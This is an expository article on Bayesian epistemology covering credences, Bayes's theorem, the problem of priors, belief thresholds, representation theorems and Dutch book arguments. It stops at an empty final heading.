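# Foundations of Bayesian epistemology and the problem of priors

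## Degrees of belief, Bayes's theorem and the problem of the priors

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief on which belief comes in degrees. A person may be nearly certain that she is alive, fairly confident that her train will arrive on time and doubtful that it will rain before evening. The theory represents each of these attitudes by a number, called a degree of belief or credence, from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences. Probabilism requires that a rational person's credences at any one time obey the rules of probability, and conditionalization fixes how they should change when she learns something. The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman and mathematician whose essay on probability was published in 1763, after his death. Philosophers of science use the theory to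 explain how experiments support hypotheses, and Bayesian statisticians use the same mathematics to analyze data.

People can satisfy both norms with very different starting credences, or priors. The problem of the priors is the question of which priors a rational person may hold, and Bayesians have never agreed on an answer.

Credence differs from chance, which is a probability in the world. A radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes. A physicist who has seen the atom decay has a credence of 1 that it did, while a colleague who missed it may still have a credence of 0.0004.

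### The rules for credences

Take a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For this simple case, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, probabilism comes to three requirements, the axioms of probability:

1. Non-negativity: no possibility has a credence below 0.
2. Normalization: the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1.
3. Additivity: the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities in which it is true.

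By additivity, a credence of 1/6 in each face of a die gives a credence of 1/2 in an even number. A credence of 1/2 in the six and 1/10 in each other face satisfies the probability axioms just as well. Bayesians call credences that obey the axioms coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain is incoherent, since the two should sum to 1. The traditional objection is that she would accept bets that together lose money whatever the weather.

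A logical truth holds in every possibility, so normalization and additivity together require a credence of 1 in every theorem of logic, however long its proof. The axioms also require credences to be exact numbers. No human being meets these requirements. Some Bayesians reply that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. Others reply that the theory can start from an idealization and relax it step by step, as physics first ignores friction and later accounts for it.

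A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. Write Cr(H) for the credence in a hypothesis H, and Cr(H | E) for the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. The ratio formula links the two wherever Cr(E) is above 0:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

The credence that a fair die lands on one, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. According to conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing more should set her new credence in H to her old credence in H given E. She sets her credence in every possibility that E excludes to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If she thought one remaining possibility twice as probable as another, she still does. This seems right, because E is true in both and so gives her no reason to favour either.

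### Bayes's theorem

People often know how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and want to know how probable the hypothesis is in the light of the evidence. Confusing these two quantities is a common mistake, and Bayes's theorem is the bridge between them. By the ratio formula the credence in H and E together equals Cr(E | H) × Cr(H). Dividing by Cr(E) gives the theorem:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

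Cr(H) is the prior, Cr(H | E) is the posterior and Cr(E | H) is the likelihood. The denominator is the total credence in the evidence, which is the credence that E and H are both true plus the credence that E is true and H is false: Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) + Cr(E | not-H) × Cr(not-H).

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has an infection, and a positive test has a probability of 0.6 if the patient has it and 0.2 if not. The test comes back positive. In Bayes's theorem, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the denominator is 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the posterior is 0.12/0.28 = 3/7, or about 0.43. The doctor should now consider the infection much more likely than before, but still less likely than not.

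Dividing the theorem for H by the theorem for not-H cancels Cr(E) and leaves the odds form:

Cr(H | E) / Cr(not-H | E) = [Cr(H) / Cr(not-H)] × [Cr(E | H) / Cr(E | not-H)]

The last factor is the Bayes factor. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the evidence is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 3/7. The odds form shows that only the ratio of 3 mattered, so likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 would have had the same effect. It also separates the effect of the evidence from the doctor's prior. On the same test result, a colleague who began at 0.02 would reach 3/52, just under 0.06, and one who began at 0.8 would reach 12/13.

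The theorem also explains why a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly when it was surprising. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, entails that the Sun deflects starlight, which Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed on 29 May 1919. When a hypothesis entails the evidence E, the likelihood is 1, so the posterior is the prior divided by Cr(E). For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.2, evidence expected with credence 0.9 raises the posterior to about 0.22, while evidence expected with credence 0.25 raises it to 0.8.

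### Three coin tosses and the choice of a prior

In Eddington's case, anyone who was uncertain of both the theory and the deflection should have become more confident of the theory. In most cases, though, the hypothesis does not entail the evidence. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens expects the next one to be black, but "the next raven is black" entails nothing about the hundred before it. Whether coherence and conditionalization support her expectation depends entirely on her prior.

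Three tosses of a coin illustrate this. There are eight possible sequences of heads and tails. One natural prior gives each sequence a credence of 1/8. Another gives each possible number of heads (none, one, two or three) a credence of 1/4, then divides it equally among the sequences with that number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured a measure of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) works through for three objects and one property. The table adds a prior that favours mixed sequences.

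| | Equal over sequences | Equal over numbers of heads | Favouring mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| HHT, HTH, THH (each) | 1/8 | 1/12 | 3/20 |
| HTT, THT, TTH (each) | 1/8 | 1/12 | 3/20 |
| TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Credence in heads on the third toss, before any toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same credence after two heads | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

After two heads in a row, only HHH and HHT remain possible. A person who began with equal credence in each sequence still has equal credence in these two, so her credence in a third head is still 1/2, and it would be 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a longer series. A person who began with equal credence in each number of heads has credence 1/4 in HHH and 1/12 in HHT, so her credence in a third head is now 3/4, and she has learned from experience. A person with the prior that favours mixture expects tails more strongly after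 seeing heads.

All three priors are coherent, and the three people update by the same rule and agree about each toss taken singly. They differ in how strongly they think one toss bears on another, and that difference was already in their priors before the first toss. Any of the three priors can be sensible. Equal credence in the sequences suits someone who is sure that the coin is fair, and equal credence in the numbers of heads suits someone who has no idea of its bias. But neither the axioms nor conditionalization requires anyone to adopt the prior that suits her situation.

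Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, so on their view a person who learns nothing from a thousand heads may be unusual without being irrational. Objective Bayesians hold that rationality demands more of a prior, typically even-handedness. This means having equal credence in possibilities between which one has no reason to discriminate. In the coin example, equal credence in sequences and equal credence in numbers of heads are both even-handed, but over different lists of possibilities, so an objective Bayesian has to say which list counts. Carnap argued that objects differ significantly only in their qualities and never merely in their labels, which favours equal credence in numbers of heads over equal credence in sequences. However, infinitely many other priors also allow learning, and Carnap further defended his own as simple and natural.

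Despite their name, objective Bayesians can hold that the same evidence permits more than one rational credence. Carnap, for example, came to accept a family of rules that differ in how quickly experience outweighs the initial even spread of credence.

### Credence and plain belief

Outside philosophy, people mostly say that they believe something or that they do not. The simplest way to connect such talk with credences is Richard Foley's threshold view, on which believing a proposition is having a sufficiently high credence in it. The corresponding claim about rationality, that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it, is called the Lockean thesis, after some suggestive remarks by John Locke. The threshold is above 1/2, but nobody has settled exactly where.

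Two paradoxes challenge the view that rational belief is credence above a threshold. In the lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A rational person's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so if the threshold is 0.99, she believes that it will lose. She believes the same of every other ticket. If she may also believe the conjunction of things she rationally believes, she may believe that every ticket will lose, though she knows that one will win. In the preface paradox, an author has checked and believes each of the 1,000 statements in her book, yet writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. If the statements are independent and her credence in each is 0.999, her credence that all are true is only about 0.37.

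A common response is to give up the principle that someone who rationally believes each of several claims may rationally believe their conjunction. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, argues for this with smaller numbers. Twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.28, and it would be odd if rationality allowed belief in something much more likely false than true. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, used versions of both paradoxes to work out how belief relates to confidence. The drawback of giving up the principle is that a rational person may hold a set of beliefs that she knows cannot all be true.

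This response leaves another difficulty. Many philosophers think that before the draw, a ticket-holder should not believe outright that her ticket will lose, however long the odds, but that she may believe it lost once she reads the result in a newspaper, even one that misprints more than one number in a thousand. If they are right, high credence is not enough for rational belief. Some therefore reserve belief for credence 1, and others treat belief and credence as separate attitudes with different roles.

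Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, tries to keep both the probability axioms and the conjunction principle. He proposes that belief requires a credence that stays high under new information. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, sets out one exact version of the rule. A proposition is stable if its credence would stay above the threshold after learning anything consistent with it, and a person should believe the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and a detective has credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 in the guilt of Adams, Brown and Clark. "Adams or Brown" is stable, because its credence would fall furthest if the detective learned that Adams is innocent, and it would then still be 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. No stronger proposition is stable, so the detective should believe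 that Adams or Brown did it and have no belief about which.

The rule blocks both the lottery and preface paradoxes. If a proposition rules out one lottery ticket, say number 1,000, but not another, say number 1, the person's credence in it falls to 1/2 once she learns that one of those two has won. No proposition more specific than "some ticket will win" is stable, so she does not believe of any given ticket that it will lose. In the preface case, a writer can believe all the statements in her book only if her credence in their conjunction is above the threshold.

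One drawback of the theory is that what the ticket-holder should believe depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she considers only two, that ticket 1 wins and that it loses, then "it loses" is stable at 0.999 and she should believe it. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* objects that the theory may leave people with too few beliefs for everyday life. Mierzewski also shows that beliefs under this rule break the standard postulates for revising all-or-nothing beliefs, known as AGM. This objection is weaker than it looks, because earlier work had shown that, on plausible assumptions, no policy that obeys those postulates can track conditionalization. Many Bayesians regard the whole question as secondary, because evidence acts on credences in any case.

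### From Bayes to cheap computing

In his essay, Bayes addressed the narrow problem of finding the chance that an event's probability lies between two chosen limits, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. His friend Richard Price sent the essay to press in 1763 and wrote more than half of its 49 pages. Price hoped it would show how a long run of uniform experience supports belief in fixed laws of nature, and through them in God.

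Scholars disagree about whether Bayes was a Bayesian. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues that he was not, because his uniform prior came from the physical set-up of an imagined experiment with balls on a table, not from anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher John Earman, finds both core norms of Bayesian epistemology in Bayes's essay. The two judgements are compatible because Bayes had the mathematics of updating, while the interpretation of probabilities as personal opinions came later.

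Pierre-Simon Laplace generalized the method. In 1814 he defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and he held that an event that has occurred N times in a row has probability (N + 1)/(N + 2) of occurring again. After two heads, the probability of a third is therefore 3/4, the same result as assigning equal credence to each possible number of heads.

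Nineteenth-century critics attacked the foundations. John Venn defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series, which leaves no room for assigning a probability to a hypothesis that is simply true or false. Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that treating cases as equally possible can give conflicting answers to the same question, depending on how one describes the cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built the tests and intervals that came to dominate scientific practice. Their approach, which became known as frequentist statistics, evaluates a method by how often it would err in repeated use and does not use priors.

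The revival began among a few people working largely outside that practice. John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1921 that logical relations of probability hold between propositions. Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he could not perceive any such relations, and proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by how she would bet. Bruno de Finetti reached a similar position in Italy and published his main statement of it in 1937. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, defended an objective view in his *Theory of Probability* of 1939. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived credences from a person's preferences among actions.

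For decades Bayesian statistics was limited to simple models because nobody could compute the posteriors of complicated ones. Simulation methods and cheap computers removed that obstacle from about 1990. Ritov, writing as a critic, argues that this success has compromised the subjective idea. A modern model may have more unknown quantities than observations, and no one has a considered opinion about thousands of them at once, so statisticians choose priors that are easy to compute with or perform well. Such a prior can contain opinions that its user never noticed. For instance, a prior that treats thousands of quantities as independent and alike makes it almost certain in advance that any two large groups of them have nearly the same average.

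## Deriving the probability rules from preferences and bets

Ramsey, Savage and de Finetti all defended probabilism by connecting credences with choices. Ramsey and Savage began with conditions on sensible preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as though she had credences that obey the probability axioms. De Finetti showed that a person whose credences break these axioms will regard as fair a set of bets that together lose her money whatever happens. Ramsey had already made this point in passing.

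### Ramsey's way of measuring credence

A person's choices depend on how probable she thinks the outcomes are and how much she wants them. Someone who turns down a gamble may doubt that she will win, or she may not care for the prize. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey found a way to separate credence from desire. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in each.

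Ramsey first looks for a proposition in which the person has a credence of 1/2. Suppose she would rather have a weekend in Paris than a pen. Offer her a choice between two gambles on a proposition p: Paris if p is true and the pen if it is false, or the pen if p is true and Paris if it is false. If she does not mind which gamble she gets, the two have the same expected utility. Writing x for her credence in p and u for the value she sets on a prize:

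x × u(Paris) + (1 − x) × u(pen) = x × u(pen) + (1 − x) × u(Paris)

This rearranges to (2x − 1) × (u(Paris) − u(pen)) = 0. Since she values the two prizes differently, x must be 1/2, whatever their exact values.

Ramsey required p to be "ethically neutral", meaning that its truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent values the prizes. The outcome of a coin toss usually qualifies, but the result of a football match may not, because a fan might want champagne if her team wins and whisky if it loses.

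Ramsey can use a coin of credence 1/2 to build a utility scale. Paris counts as 100 and the pen as 0. If she is indifferent between a dinner for certain and a coin toss for Paris or the pen, the dinner is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a concert for certain and a coin toss for Paris or the dinner, the concert is worth 75. Repeated halving makes the scale as fine as needed.

We can then use the scale to measure her credence in any other proposition. Suppose she is indifferent between the concert for certain and a gamble that pays Paris if the government wins Friday's vote and the pen if it loses. The gamble is worth 100 times her credence that the government will win, and the concert is worth 75, so her credence is 0.75.

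The same method gives conditional credences, and from them Ramsey derived the probability rules. Suppose she is indifferent between "the dinner if p, otherwise the pen" and "Paris if both p and q, otherwise the pen". The two gambles differ only if p is true, and in that case she is swapping a dinner worth 50 for a gamble on q worth 100 or nothing. Her credence in q given p is therefore 1/2. But the gambles are also worth 50 × Cr(p) and 100 × Cr(p and q), so

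Cr(p and q) = Cr(p) × 1/2 = Cr(p) × Cr(q | p)

The same argument applied to not-q gives Cr(p and not-q) = Cr(p) × Cr(not-q | p). Her credences in q given p and in not-q given p sum to 1, so adding this equation to the one for q gives Cr(p and q) + Cr(p and not-q) = Cr(p), which is an instance of additivity.

The derivation assumes part of its conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain, Ramsey's definitions presuppose that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1. The equation above uses 1 − x for the credence in not-p. The method cannot detect that someone has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, because it calculates her credence in not-A by subtracting her credence in A from 1.

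Bradley's *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* attributes some of the confusion about Ramsey's aims to a failure to distinguish measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. Ramsey's own view changed. *Truth and Probability* treats expected utility as a rough psychological theory of how people act, but his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the probability rules as a condition for acting consistently on that theory.

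### Savage's theorem

Savage removed the need for an ethically neutral proposition. He described a decision with three ingredients: states of the world, outcomes that a person might care about, and acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, assigns "dry but encumbered" to rain and to sunshine alike. His main axioms concern a person's preferences among all possible acts:

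- She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it when she gets it only in certain states, unless she regards those states as impossible.
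- If she would rather win a prize on one event than on another, she would rather do so whatever the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them would not reverse her preference.

A further axiom covers acts with infinitely many outcomes. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey the axioms, there are a probability function and a utility scale on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility scale is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

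The proof first defines comparisons of probability in terms of preferences between bets. A person finds rain more probable than snow if she would rather win $100 on rain than on snow. The sure-thing principle then implies that she also finds "rain or fog" more probable than "snow or fog", if fog excludes both, because the two bets pay the same in fog. This is a form of additivity that doesn't use numbers. The numbers come from the axiom about small events, which implies that she can divide the states into, say, 1,000 events that she finds almost equally probable. If she finds rain more probable than 300 of them together and less probable than 301, her credence in rain is about 0.3, and finer and finer divisions determine it exactly.

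The theorem needs a great many preferences. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that Savage's axioms concern every conceivable comparison between acts, and that conditions like the one about small events have no content for a finite list of options. Therefore, no record of a person's actual choices could show that she satisfies all the axioms.

### From preferences to credences

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguish two uses of these theorems. Some philosophers use them to say what credences and utilities are, and others use them to justify the rules that credences should be coherent and that people should maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reject both uses, mainly because a probability function can fit a person's choices without describing her beliefs.

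Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that a different set of credences can fit the same choices. Suppose someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and we multiply each of her credences by 9 and add 1. On this new scale, which runs from 1 to 10, she believes "heads" and "tails" each to degree 5.5 but "heads or tails" to degree 10 rather than 11, so her degrees of belief are not additive. Suppose also that she values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by her new degree of belief in it, adding the results and subtracting the plain sum of the utilities. This value is always nine times the expected utility calculated from her original credences, so she makes the same choices as before. Savage's theorem shows that only one probability function fits her if she maximizes expected utility, but it does not show that she does.

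Squaring each credence gives a rival description that stays on the usual scale. The person then has a credence of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails, and weights outcomes by the square roots of her credences. Alan Hájek used such cases to argue that if fitting a coherent description showed that someone was coherent, then also fitting an incoherent one would show that she was not.

Interpretivists reply that there is no further fact about which description is true. They hold that having a certain credence is just having choices that are best explained by attributing it, as having a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is just having one of 68 degrees Fahrenheit. According to Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory*, realists about credences have to say whether the alternatives are different psychological models or notational variants of the usual one. Simplicity favours the usual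 one, since it needs no square roots or subtractions. Zynda allowed that such considerations might single it out, but they are not part of the theorem.

The interpretivist view, on which credences are nothing but patterns in preferences, has the odd consequence that someone with no preferences has no credences. Lina Eriksson and Hájek (2007) imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still thinks some things more probable than others.

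Another objection is that the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose a saver is indifferent between $100 if there is a currency crash and $100 if there is not. Savage's method would assign her a credence of 1/2 in a crash. But if she expects $100 to be worth half as much to her after a crash, the same indifference fits a credence of 2/3, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. Savage's axioms require her to prefer more money to less in both states, which she does, but they allow the difference to matter more in one state than in the other. His theorem yields a unique probability function only if we stipulate that the difference matters equally in both.

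When the value of a prize depends on the state, one remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that the prize becomes "enough money to buy a bicycle" instead of "$100". But the axioms then require the agent to rank acts that give this outcome in every state, including states where it could not occur. For example, a man may value everything less if his wife dies in surgery, and no redescription makes "a happy evening with her" possible in that state.

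Real people also break the axioms. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black, but would also rather win it for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow". The bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. No coherent credences can explain both preferences if people maximize expected utility, because the first requires more credence in red than in black and the second requires less.

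Savage replied to such cases by treating the axioms as normative standards, which people should want to meet on reflection, much as they want their beliefs to be consistent even though they often are not. The economist Maurice Allais had put to him a pair of choices in which most people are tempted to violate the sure-thing principle, and Savage was tempted too. After writing out the options as lottery tickets, he changed one of his answers and said that he had corrected an error.

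The normative reply depends on the axioms being requirements of reason. Some people who prefer the red ball stand by their choice after reflection, because they think it reasonable to avoid unknown odds. The axiom about small events is also hard to see as a requirement of reason, since someone who thinks only about a handful of possibilities has done nothing wrong. Nor does the reply solve Zynda's problem. Even if everyone should have preferences that satisfy the axioms, it does not follow that everyone should have coherent credences, unless a person's credences are the ones the theorem assigns to her.

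### A sure loss from incoherent credences

The Dutch book argument is simpler. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She should regard $75 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 as a fair price for one that pays $100 if A is false. A bookmaker who knows her credences but has no information she lacks sells her both tickets.

| | A is true | A is false |
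|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

She pays $105 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return $100. If her credences summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. With credences of 0.60 and 0.30, she would collect $90 and then pay out $100.

The Dutch book theorem states that every violation of the probability axioms allows a set of bets like this. The proof for additivity generalizes the example. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, and let a, b and c be a person's credences in A, in B and in "A or B". Additivity requires c = a + b. Suppose c is less than a + b. The bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on A for $a and a $1 ticket on B for $b, and buys a $1 ticket on "A or B" from her for $c.

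| | Ticket on A pays her | Ticket on B pays her | She pays on "A or B" | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | c − a − b |
| B is true | 0 | 1 | 1 | c − a − b |
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | 0 | c − a − b |

The payouts cancel in every case, and she has paid a + b but received only c. If c is larger than a + b, the bookmaker reverses all three trades, and she loses c − a − b. The arguments for the other axioms are simpler. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth will accept 90 cents for a ticket on which she is certain to owe a dollar. Someone with a negative credence will pay a bookmaker to take a ticket on which she may also owe a dollar.

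The theorem would give no reason to be coherent if coherent people were equally exposed to a sure loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at prices matching coherent credences loses in every possible case. A coherent person assigns each of these bets an expected value of zero, so any finite set of them also has an expected value of zero, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative one.

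*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the M-Phi blog, gives a geometrical proof of both theorems, due to de Finetti. A person's credences in A and not-A are plotted as a point, here (0.75, 0.30). The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0), where A is true, and (0, 1), where it is false. The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between these worlds. In general, coherent credences are the weighted averages of the possible worlds. The nearest coherent point to (0.75, 0.30) is (0.725, 0.275), and the arrow from that point to hers is (0.025, 0.025). This arrow gives the stakes for bets that together lose her money in both worlds, which are equal amounts on A and not-A. If her credences were on the line, no choice of stakes would lose her money in both worlds. The nearest coherent point is also closer than hers to the truth in both worlds, which is the basis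 of the accuracy argument for probabilism.

The size of the sure loss can also measure how incoherent a person is. Andrews proposes testing AI language models this way, using the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of total stakes. In the example, that is $5 on $200, or 2.5 cents per dollar. The test compares a model's forecasts only with each other, so nobody has to know which came true.

The converse theorem covers finitely many bets made at one time. A coherent person can still face a book of infinitely many bets if she violates countable additivity, or a book of bets spread over time if she plans to update badly.

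### Refusing the bets and combining them

Someone with incoherent credences can decline to bet. She may never meet a clever bookmaker, or she may see the loss coming. People do not always accept bets they consider fair, because they may be afraid of losing a large sum or have what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that it also matters whether someone is buying or selling a bet, since a seller gets money now and a buyer may get it much later.

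Some defenders imagine a person who has to post odds and accept any bets at them. She would be foolish to post incoherent odds against a competent opponent. But her odds can differ from her credences. Suppose she knows that some mathematical claim is either a logical truth or a contradiction but has no idea which. If she posts odds of 1/2, an opponent who knows the answer can make a sure profit, so she may do better to guess and post 0 or 1. A credence of 1/2 still seems reasonable given what she knows.

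Another weak point is the assumption that individually fair bets are also fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for his bus fare. He might take either of two $2 wagers but not both, since losing both would leave him without the fare. The proof of additivity assumes that the bets on A and B are worth as much to the bettor together as the sum of their separate values. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* lists this assumption as a premise called the package principle.

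Defenders usually reply that the bets should pay in utility rather than dollars. This solves the bus fare problem, because the ride home is then part of what the man stakes. But it assumes that utilities add up across bets, and someone who doubts that credences must be additive may ask why the prices of bets should be. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, regards this as the important objection that remains after the familiar ones about refusing bets and imaginary bookmakers have been answered.

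The idea of a fair bet raises a related difficulty. The ticket on A costs $75, so the person wins $25 if A is true and loses $75 if it is false. Weighting these results by her credences gives 0.75 × $25 − 0.30 × $75 = −$3.75. By this calculation she should reject the ticket, and the bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss. The ticket looks fair only if she multiplies the $100 prize by 0.75 and subtracts the price, which ignores her credence in not-A. The two methods agree whenever her credences in A and not-A sum to 1. Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that the standard link between credences and fair bets therefore presupposes part of what the argument is meant to prove. The objection leaves her credences incoherent, because the two methods still value the same ticket differently, but it makes the sure loss a less direct consequence of those credences.

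### Sure gains

Hájek observed that incoherent credences also make sure gains possible. The person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 considers $75 and $30 fair prices for selling the tickets as well as for buying them. If a bookmaker buys both from her, she collects $105 and pays out $100, for a sure gain of $5. A person with coherent credences has no such opportunity, because no set of bets at her own fair prices is sure to win. If the possibility of a sure loss shows that one should be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to show that one should not. Hájek calls this the Czech book argument.

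He also proposed a repair, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. This removes the advantage of incoherence. Someone with coherent credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would buy the same two tickets for $65 and $30, for a sure gain of $5. By the converse theorem, she is still safe from sure losses, because a set of fair or favourable bets never has a negative expected value for her. An incoherent person can get the same sure gains but is also open to sure losses. The repair answers the mirror argument, though it still relies on the package principle.

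### Whether losing money is a fault in belief

Even a successful argument of this kind might show only that incoherent credences are imprudent, because a belief can harm the person who holds it without being unreasonable. A prisoner whose captors punish him for believing that the war is lost has a practical reason to believe that it isn't, but no evidence that it isn't.

Ramsey wrote that if a person broke the probability rules, her choices would depend on how the options were presented to her, which would be absurd. On Armendt's reading, a sure loss to a bookmaker only illustrates this absurdity. The fault is what Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency, or giving two different values to the same thing at the same time. In the proof for additivity, where A and B are incompatible, a ticket on "A or B" pays the same in every case as a pair of tickets on A and on B, yet the person values the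 single ticket at c and the pair at a different amount, a + b. She has this fault even if she never bets, and even if someone pays her to stay incoherent.

The diagnosis that an incoherent person values the same thing in two ways fits violations of additivity best. Someone unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she has not heard of the proof, breaks the axioms by having a credence below 1 in a necessary truth, but she need not be valuing anything in two ways. Even with additivity, a person who rejects the package principle will deny that one ticket on "A or B" and separate tickets on A and on B count as the same thing when valuing them.

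David Christensen tries to free the argument from betting behaviour. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* he criticizes the usual practice of linking beliefs to preferences by definition. He claims only that a credence of 0.75 in A justifies regarding certain odds as fair, whether or not the person would bet at them or has ever thought about bets. If her credences justify a set of bets that is bound to lose, the credences are defective, and the loss only reveals the defect. To avoid trouble over combined bets, his later version considers "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argues that if credences are defective in simple agents, the same credences are defective in everyone.

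The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that even in a simple agent the fault may lie in the combination of credences and preferences, not in the credences alone, since the same credences might do no harm alongside other preferences. This is a fair objection to the claim that the argument is purely about belief. A more modest conclusion still holds. If someone uses her credences to value options in the standard way, and values a set of bets at the sum of their separate values, she will value some options inconsistently if her credences are incoherent.

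Some evidence also suggests that incoherence and error go together in practice. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who tested whether language models' forecasts were consistent with each other and found that consistency predicted accuracy. This does not show that coherence makes forecasters accurate, since capable forecasters may simply tend to be both coherent and accurate.

### What counts as a guaranteed loss

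Anna Mahtani raises a different problem in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose, but "guaranteed" has many readings. It usually means that the bets lose in every possible world. On the standard philosophical account of names, George Orwell is Eric Blair in every possible world where he exists. A reader who knows Orwell's novels but has never heard of Blair therefore counts as exploitable unless she is certain that Orwell is Blair. On another reading, the bets must lose whatever the non-logical words mean. Bets on "Orwell is Blair" are then not guaranteed to lose, because the two names could have referred to different people.

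A further reading considers only the worlds in which the person has her actual credences. This is natural because the bookmaker knows her credences and designs the bets around them. But it makes anyone who is uncertain of her own credences exploitable. Suppose her credence in P is 0.5, but she is only 90 percent sure of this. She will sell a ticket for 90 pence that pays £1 if her credence in P is 0.5, and she will lose 10 pence in every world considered.

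Each reading has its own version of the probability axioms, and the claim that some other credences are guaranteed to be more accurate requires the same choice between readings. Mahtani considers combining the readings, accepting the requirements that follow from every one of them, and picking one as correct. She finds problems with each approach and concludes that neither kind of theorem can justify any principle of rationality.

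This conclusion seems stronger than the examples support. The readings differ on names, on necessary truths that take work to discover, and on knowledge of one's own mind. The person with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A loses $5 on every reading. But a defender who relies on this agreement has to explain why the ordinary cases count and the disputed ones do not, and the theorems contain no such explanation.

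### Cox's derivation

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox proposed a way to derive the probability rules without bets or preferences. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a real number, that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B. Since "A and B and C" must get the same value however one groups its parts, the function that combines plausibilities has to satisfy an equation, and if the function is smooth enough, every solution to that equation is multiplication on a suitable scale. Cox concluded that anyone who reasons this way has degrees of belief that obey the probability rules after rescaling. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample with finitely many possibilities, in which plausibilities satisfy Cox's assumptions but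 no rescaling turns them into probabilities. Finitely many possibilities give only finitely many plausibility values, so the equation has to hold for only a few combinations of numbers, which is not enough to force multiplication. The theorem holds if one adds that the possible plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every number in their range. This demand resembles Savage's axiom about small events, and it is just as hard to defend as a requirement of reason on someone considering three coin tosses.

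## Testing credences by their accuracy

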